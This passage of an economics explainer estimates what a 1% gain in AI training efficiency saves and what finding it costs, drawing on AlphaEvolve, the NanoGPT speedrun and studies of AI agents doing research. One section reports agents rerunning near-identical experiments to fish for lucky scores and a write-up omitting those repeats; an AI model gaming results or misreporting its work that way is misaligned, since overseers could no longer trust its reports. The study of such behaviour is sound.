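| 1% lower loss, corrected fit | $140 million run | 1.92 | $67 million | $128 million |

On the same run, a 1% fall in loss is worth 18 to 48 times as much as a 1% gain in compute efficiency. A manager who hears that a team "improved training by 1%" and assumes the wrong measure will misjudge the value of the improvement by that factor. The mistake is easy to make in either direction because researchers track loss, while finance departments track spending.

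At the example run's predicted loss of 1.88, a 1% fall has a multiplier of 7.4 and saves $121 million. Changing the irreducible loss by one standard error in either direction only moves the saving to $101 million or $139 million, because the saving can't exceed the cost of the run. The same change moves the value at equal budget to about $360 million or nearly $17 billion, so using the second formula for a gain this large requires a much better estimate of the irreducible loss than anyone has now.

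The $40 billion in the table is close to what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% gain saves $396 million of that only if the method makes all of the compute cheaper, including inference for customers, and few methods do.

### When a gain touches only part of the bill

If a gain applies to a fraction s of the spending, the whole bill falls by a smaller percentage:

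fall in the whole bill = s × (1 − 1/m)

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI's compilation of press reports. Suppose a new pretraining method makes half of that R&D compute 1% more efficient. That half is 21% of total spending, so s is 21% and the company saves 0.21%, or about $20 million. Applying the 1% to the whole $9.7 billion would give $96 million, nearly five times too much.

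The rule also sets a ceiling. However large m becomes, the bill can't fall by more than s.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose computer programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. The researchers applied it to a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavily repeated operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices for Gemini by dividing them into blocks. The system found a better way to divide them, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

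A kernel running at 1.23 times its old speed takes 18.7% less time. By the share rule, for that to shorten training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of the training time before the change. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only 5.3%. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the researcher Alexander Novikov described the 1% as an end-to-end saving, so it already applies to the whole run.

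Google DeepMind gives no dollar figure, but a 1% cut in chip time would save $1.4 million on the example run and $10 million on a run costing $1 billion. This estimate uses no scaling law, which makes it more dependable than most. The faster kernel improves utilisation by doing the same calculation in less time, so the model should come out practically the same.

AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention, another operation in these models, up to 32.5% faster. We can't calculate what this saves without knowing the operation's share of a run. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, that would be worth about $280 million a year if it could use all of the recovered capacity.

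Much larger gains are possible where engineers have done less tuning. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That halves the chip-hours for the run. Klarna still probably saved fewer dollars than Google did with its 1% gain, because a payments company's models are likely to be far cheaper to train than Gemini.

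### How gains combine, recur and expire

Independent gains that affect the same part of the bill multiply. Ten gains of 1% multiply efficiency by 1.01^10, or 1.105, and cut that part of the bill by 9.5%. Seventy of them double efficiency. At equal performance, each gain saves less than the one before because the bill has already shrunk. On the example run, the first saves $1.39 million and the seventieth about $0.70 million. A developer that keeps spending the full $140 million gets $1.4 million worth of extra compute from each gain.

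Savings on separate parts of the training bill add together. If a faster kernel cuts the cost of pretraining by 1%, a better scheduler cuts the cost of reinforcement learning by 2%, and each stage is half of the bill, the total falls by 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%.

A method can also keep saving money in later runs, so 1% of a single run's cost can understate the total saving. Suppose a developer does one final run a year and its cost grows 2.4-fold each time, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found for the largest runs up to 2023. If the first run costs $140 million, the next two cost $336 million and $806 million. A 1% gain that applies to all three saves $12.7 million, about nine times as much as on the first run alone.

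But methods go out of date. A better setting for one optimiser is worth nothing once the developer switches to another, and a kernel tuned for one generation of chips may need tuning again for the next. If there is an even chance each year that something replaces the method, the expected saving over the three runs falls from $12.7 million to about $5 million:

$1.39 million + ½ × $3.33 million + ¼ × $7.98 million ≈ $5.0 million

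Independent discovery shortens the useful life further. If a rival would have published the same trick before the second run, only the $1.4 million saved on the first run is attributable to the developer's own discovery.

### Smaller models that train for longer

A developer can also use a training gain to make the model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on enough extra text to reach the same loss.

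The next table uses the corrected Chinchilla fit to quantify this tradeoff. It starts from the compute-optimal model for the example run and shows what smaller models would need to match its loss of 1.88.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training cost | Arithmetic per token at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 trillion | $139 million | 2 × 10^12 FLOP |
| 500 billion | 41 trillion | $175 million | 10^12 FLOP |
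| 250 billion | 290 trillion | $620 million | 5 × 10^11 FLOP |

Halving the model's size adds $36 million, or 26%, to the cost of training. It saves about 10^12 FLOP per token at inference, so the developer recovers the extra cost after about 25 trillion tokens, assuming chip utilisation is the same in inference as in training. If utilisation is half as high in inference, the developer recovers it after about 13 trillion. Halving the model again costs a further $445 million, which takes roughly 630 trillion more tokens to recover. According to the fit, a model with fewer than about 150 billion parameters could not reach this loss, however much text it was trained on.

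Suppose the developer finds a method with a multiplier of 1.26. At equal performance, it would save $29 million on the original run. Alternatively, the developer could spend the same $139 million training the 500-billion-parameter model, match the planned loss and roughly halve the cost of serving customers. If serving the larger model would have cost $200 million over its lifetime, this would save about $100 million, more than three times the saving on training. The smaller model would also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts.

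This assumes that the multiplier holds for models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal, but some gains shrink in such models, as Wen and colleagues found for optimisers. It also assumes that two models with the same loss are equally useful. Epoch AI warns in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that small models trained heavily on the output of larger ones seem more brittle, and that below some size a model probably can't be a good general-purpose agent.

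### How fast inference prices have fallen

Epoch AI wrote that piece in reply to Toby Ord, whose findings implied that longer reasoning adds a cost developers cannot spread over many users, as they can with training. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive to use at first, but estimates that the cost of a given ability then falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

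The most careful measurement comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used to complete a test. They then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell among models that offered the best combination of price and score:

| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
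|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32 |

The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. On the science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

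Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the study looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so hosts must compete on price. Their costs fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year on the first two tests, or about 3.2-fold after adjusting for hardware that gets 30% cheaper each year. The remaining improvement includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, as well as techniques for running models faster. Some of it therefore comes from better training, which lowered the cost of inference because developers used it to make models smaller.

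Other studies report very different rates because they measure different things. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of matching a given test score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for GPT-4's score on difficult science questions. It used the price per token, which misses the extra tokens that reasoning models write. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, declines of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. But it tracked prices within a market tier, not for a fixed ability, and a mid-tier model today is much better than one from 2023.

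Falling inference costs limit how long a developer can save money by serving a model more efficiently. If the same ability costs a fifth as much to provide a year later, most of the savings come in the model's first months.

### Why spending rises anyway

If developers had kept their models at the same level of ability, a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods would have cut the compute they needed by two-thirds each year. Instead, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six), according to the online entry *Epoch AI*.

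Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. Compute is getting cheaper, but use is growing faster, so total spending climbs. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price of a task halves and people do three times as many, spending rises by half.

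Within a company, the saving usually frees up chips rather than cash, because the developer owns the chips or has already agreed to pay for them. A 1% saving on the example run frees about 694,000 chip-hours, or 10^24 FLOP. Adding that compute to the run would lower its loss by only about 0.0001. The same compute would be enough for up to 10,000 research trial runs of 10^20 FLOP each, the size at which Chen and colleagues compared network designs. Many developers would probably choose the trial runs, which might lead to further savings.

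The value of those chip-hours depends on what else the developer could do with them. They are worth $1.4 million at $2 an hour, or $1.9 million at $2.74, the rate for October's completed rentals. A developer that is turning away customers for lack of chips might value them even more, while one with idle chips would gain almost nothing.

For most of 2026, chips were scarce. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and customers still wanted more. The reports of unsold servers in late November suggest that the shortage may be easing.

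Cheaper compute is only one reason for the growth, and may not be the main one. Models can do more than they could a year ago, so people would use them more even at the old prices. *The Price of Progress* also found that the cost of running the best available model on its tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. The best models are larger and reason for longer. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the best score rises tenfold.

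To find the saving, a developer has to compare this year's bill with what the same work would have cost under the old method, not with last year's bill.

### Who gets the benefit

A 1% efficiency gain saves every developer the same percentage of the compute spending it affects, so most of the dollars saved go to the largest spenders. The gain is worth $396 million a year to a company that spends $40 billion a year on that compute, and about $50,000 to a university group that spends $5 million.

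Better methods also change what each developer can build. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapting a distinction from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for developers who were already ahead.

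The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. For language models, if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, matching the $140 million example run would cost $47 million after one year, $16 million after two and $5 million after three, even with no fall in chip prices.

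Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large company, a smaller company and an individual, whose budgets stay constant while methods improve. The large company is the first to train a model with some new ability, followed later by the smaller company and eventually by the individual. By then the large company can train a much better model on the same budget. Better methods therefore spread existing abilities widely without closing the gap between the leader and the rest.

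There are exceptions. Followers catch up on tasks that have a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because a leader that is already over 99% accurate has little room to improve. In a direct contest such as financial trading, a tiny lead can be worth so much that a leader may value a 1% gain well above what it saves in compute. The lead also widens if large developers raise their budgets faster than small ones or keep their best methods secret.

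Secrecy keeps a method from competitors for a while. By 2023 leading developers had largely stopped publishing their methods, and Pilz and colleagues thought that these now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. AlphaEvolve's kernel gain illustrates how hard it is to remain the only developer with an idea. Within the same year, *KernelEvolve* (2025) described a similar system at Meta, which made kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the company's production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours.

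Rivals can also catch up without learning the method, by training on a stronger model's output. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This gap shows how long a lead in ability lasts, but not how quickly a training method spreads, because the followers may have reached the same ability in a more expensive way.

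If one of five developers, each spending $1 billion on training, discovers a 1% gain and the other four copy it, they save $49.5 million together, of which the discoverer saves $9.9 million. The discoverer still saves that amount after the others copy the gain, but competition might take it away if all five lower their prices and pass the saving on to customers. Prices of cheaper models were still falling in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, Anthropic had announced that the price of Claude Sonnet 5 would rise from $2 to $3 per million input tokens on 1 September, then cancelled the increase three weeks beforehand.

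## Weighing the saving against the cost of finding it

A 1% gain saves $1.4 million on the example run, but finding it also costs money. The developer has to pay for researchers' time, compute for experiments, including those on ideas that fail, and larger runs to check that the gain holds at scale. The developer saves money overall only if these costs total less than the gain saves.

### The price of 1% in the NanoGPT speedrun

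Companies don't publish what they pay for each improvement. The best public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight H100s to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on web text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records brought the time down from about 45 minutes to under 2.

In July 2026 METR estimated how much work these records had taken. Two prolific contributors told METR they had spent an estimated 142 hours on six of their records. Together those six cut training time by 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. This gave 10 hours for each 1%, but the model's estimates for those six records were 37% too low. Correcting for that gives about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour at $150 an hour, which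 METR rounds to $2,500.

The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and the $2,500 includes that time. One contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and the only idea that worked cut training time by 3.1%. For another record, the contributor explored for about 20 hours before having anything to test, and the record saved only 0.7%.

METR left out other costs too. Some records drew on published research, and METR didn't count the hours spent on that research. One contributor also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, separately from the work on any record. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average, so including it could double the price. METR also left out compute, but this matters less because the two contributors had each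 spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records.

Before January 2025, finding a 1% saving cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly bringing in techniques others had already developed. A company that already uses the published techniques should expect to pay the later price, or more.

Savings within the speedrun are too small to repay this work. The record as of March 2026 is 85.56 seconds, and a run of that length costs about 38 cents at $2 per chip-hour. A 1% gain saves 0.4 cents, so someone would have to train the model about 660,000 times to recover $2,500. The work pays for itself only if the method also helps in much larger runs. This has happened at least once. A contributor invented the Muon optimiser for the speedrun, and many developers have since adopted it.

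### Where the saving breaks even

If a 1% gain costs $2,500 to find and carries over in full, it pays for itself on any run that costs more than $2,500 ÷ 0.01, or $250,000. On the example run, the gain saves about 556 times what it cost to find.

This is the most favourable case. A developer will usually want to test the method in a larger run first, and it may fail there. Allowing for both gives:

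break-even cost of the final run = (search + confirming run) ÷ (chance that the gain holds × fraction saved)

The table assumes a 1% gain and a search cost of $2,500. That cost includes the earlier failures, so the chance of failure here covers only methods that have already worked on a small model.

| Confirming run | Chance that the gain holds | Break-even cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $250,000 |
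| None | 25% | $1 million |
| $100,000 | 100% | $10 million |
| $100,000 | 25% | $41 million |
| $1 million | 100% | $100 million |
| $1 million | 25% | $401 million |

With a confirming run of $100,000 and a one-in-four chance of success, the threshold is $41 million, 164 times as high as in the simple case. The search cost now has little effect on it. If finding the gain cost ten times as much, $25,000, the threshold would rise only to $50 million.

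In the rows without a confirming run, a method that fails at scale is assumed to do no harm. If a failed method made the final run 1% more expensive, a developer who adopted untested methods with a one-in-four chance of success would lose 0.5% of the run's cost on average, and would not break even on a run of any size.

A developer can't solve this by testing at nearly full size, because the test must cost less than the gain is expected to save. On the example run, a one-in-four chance of a 1% gain is worth $347,000 on average. That buys 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 1/400 of the final run's compute. So even if the developer spends the whole expected saving on the test, it still has to extrapolate the result 400-fold.

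Random variation makes the test even harder. METR retrained the small model more than 40 times to confirm each claimed improvement in its own study, which costs about $15 in chip time at the price above. Repeating a $100,000 run 40 times would cost $4 million, nearly three times what the gain saves on the example run.

Developers can reduce the cost by testing several gains together. Suppose a developer finds ten possible gains of 1%, each with a one-in-four chance of holding, and tries them all in a single $1 million run. The search adds $25,000 to the cost of the run, and the expected saving is about 2.5%, so the threshold is $41 million instead of $401 million. However, a single run doesn't show which of the ten changes helped, and a harmful change can cancel out a useful one.

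Estimating from a company's whole research budget gives a far higher cost per 1% gain than $2,500. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. Tripling efficiency takes about 110 successive gains of 1%, so if that money had bought a threefold gain and nothing else, each 1% would have cost $41 million, excluding salaries. A 1% saving was worth about $5 million on that year's final runs, but $50 million on all $5 billion of R&D compute. On these numbers, the research would not have paid for itself through cheaper final runs alone, but it would have paid for itself in about a year if it had also made all the experiments cheaper.

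The $41 million overestimates the true price, because the same spending also produced new abilities, training data and models that OpenAI never released. But $2,500 is probably much too low for a company whose engineers have already spent years tuning the training code. The true price could be almost anywhere in between, so a team working on 1% gains could be a bargain or barely worth its budget.

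### When an AI agent is better value

METR mainly wanted to compare people with AI agents. An agent may find a few improvements quickly and cheaply, then run out of ideas, while a person starts more slowly but keeps finding more. METR calls the budget at which both have achieved the same improvement the agent's expenditure horizon. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. For example, if a person finds a 1% improvement for every $2,500 spent, an agent that has found 1.3% after spending about $3,300 is at its horizon.

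Six models each tried to improve the record from March 2026. They had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300.

In most of the runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was partly responsible, because the agents always had all the chips available and used them wastefully. A better set-up would make the same improvements cheaper, but METR doubts it would lead to larger ones.

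Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retrained the final versions they had produced. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the fastest result will appear to improve steadily even if none of the changes helps.

The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had remaining gains of about 1.5% and 1%. If Opus 4.8 used its full $10,000, each 1% cost about $6,700, well above the human price. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup. Some of the other changes depended on the exact rules of the contest, such as stopping as soon as the model reached the target loss, and would save nothing in another training run. Counting only the acceptable changes raises the price to about $11,000 for each 1%. A 1% gain at that price still breaks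 even on a $1.1 million training run if it carries over and needs no confirming run.

The horizons depend heavily on how much money people need for each 1%. If they need $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400.

### Two tests of AI as a researcher

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI can make the search much cheaper.

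In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Neither had seen the published method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes during reinforcement learning. Sol's best attempt achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

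Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, even though their own reasoning indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up omitted its repeats. A developer who uses such agents therefore has to pay people to check the work, which adds to the cost of the search.

Newer models that had probably seen the published paper in training did better, but they still fell short of its results because knowing the right idea wasn't enough to make it work. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reproducing the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments.

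Results were much better on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments and learn from them. Its eight research tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

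Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as those best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, most of which was the expert's pay. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on these tasks has doubled about every three months.

The results are compatible because the tests measure different kinds of work. TasteVal's tasks come with a quick and reliable score, and a participant can do well by tuning and combining known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. In Epoch AI's test, the agents had to find a new method that improved on an already strong one, and do the coding and analysis themselves. They were also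 compared with a human research project that had already succeeded, whereas TasteVal's experts started on a new problem with the same 40 GPU-hours as the models.

The two studies also measure success differently. A model can match an expert's score with less than half the compute and still not end up with a much better result. On TasteVal, the quality of the leading models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration seen in their efficiency.

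Having a clear score may explain part of the difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The experts still had the score, which put the model at a disadvantage. Full-scale research is more like the hidden-score version, because nobody knows for certain whether a gain holds until the large run is over.

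How much a developer saves by choosing experiments well depends on how much of the search cost goes to experiments. If they account for 80%, making them 2.3 times as efficient cuts the total search cost by 0.8 × (1 − 1/2.3), or 45%. The speedrun's contributors paid little for compute, so cheaper labour would save them far more. Neither change makes a confirming run cheaper. If that run costs $100,000 and has a one-in-four chance of success, even a free search would lower the threshold only from $41 million to $40 million.

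AI could help more by improving that chance. If better judgement raised it from one in four to one in two, the threshold would fall to $20.5 million. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are still worse than the experts at judging results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

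### How the price rises

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further 1% usually costs more than the last. Economists describe this with a formula that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^−β × I^λ

A is the level of efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and λ measures how well people can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.

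The ratio r = λ ÷ β is called the returns to research effort. If effort grows steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast in the long run. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for the productivity of the American economy. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, they found an r of about 1.25 for software in several fields, including computer vision and computer chess.

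If λ is 1, the effort needed for another 1% grows in proportion to A^β. Starting from $2,500, the price rises like this:

| Returns to research effort | β | Next 1% after efficiency doubles | Next 1% after it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (software) | 0.8 | $4,400 | $15,800 |
| 0.25 (American economy) | 4 | $40,000 | $25 million |

Under the software estimate, efficiency could improve about 2,700-fold before finding the next 1% cost as much as it saved on a $140 million run. Under the estimate for the whole economy, it could improve only about fivefold. Runs to confirm the improvements would lower both limits.

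In the speedrun's own records, the labour behind each 1% improvement stayed about the same as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β near zero. METR was surprised by this and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Its estimates of the hours worked are also too rough to rule out a moderate increase.

Efficiency research can still be a good investment as its price rises, because training runs are getting more expensive too. If efficiency triples every year and β is 0.8, the next 1% gain costs 3^0.8, or 2.4, times as much after a year. The cost of the largest final runs also grew 2.4 times a year up to 2023, so the value of a 1% gain would have risen almost exactly as fast as its price. If spending on training levelled off while efficiency kept improving, each 1% gain would cost more to find but save no more than before.

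Estimates of r are uncertain because research effort is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that software may improve partly because researchers have more compute for experiments, so counting only people would overstate their contribution. The estimates also depend on whether one counts only people working on the leading projects or everyone in the field, since the smaller group often grows much faster.

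Such series can contain little information about how research effort affects productivity. In the American data, the two rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for estimating β and λ separately. The data gave only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all.

AI might offset the rising cost of finding further savings by making research more productive as it improves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for AI progress to keep speeding up without more staff or compute, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point currently raises it by roughly 9%, based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, though they think this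 figure has been rising.

The TasteVal trend is equivalent to about 15% per point, but it covers only efficiency with experiments on small tasks that are easy to score. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that adding this trend to the model would make progress self-sustaining under most of the published assumptions if AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, this would happen only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the research budget. Until AI contributes enough to make progress self-sustaining, a developer that wants to keep finding gains at the same rate has to keep spending more on researchers, experiments or both.
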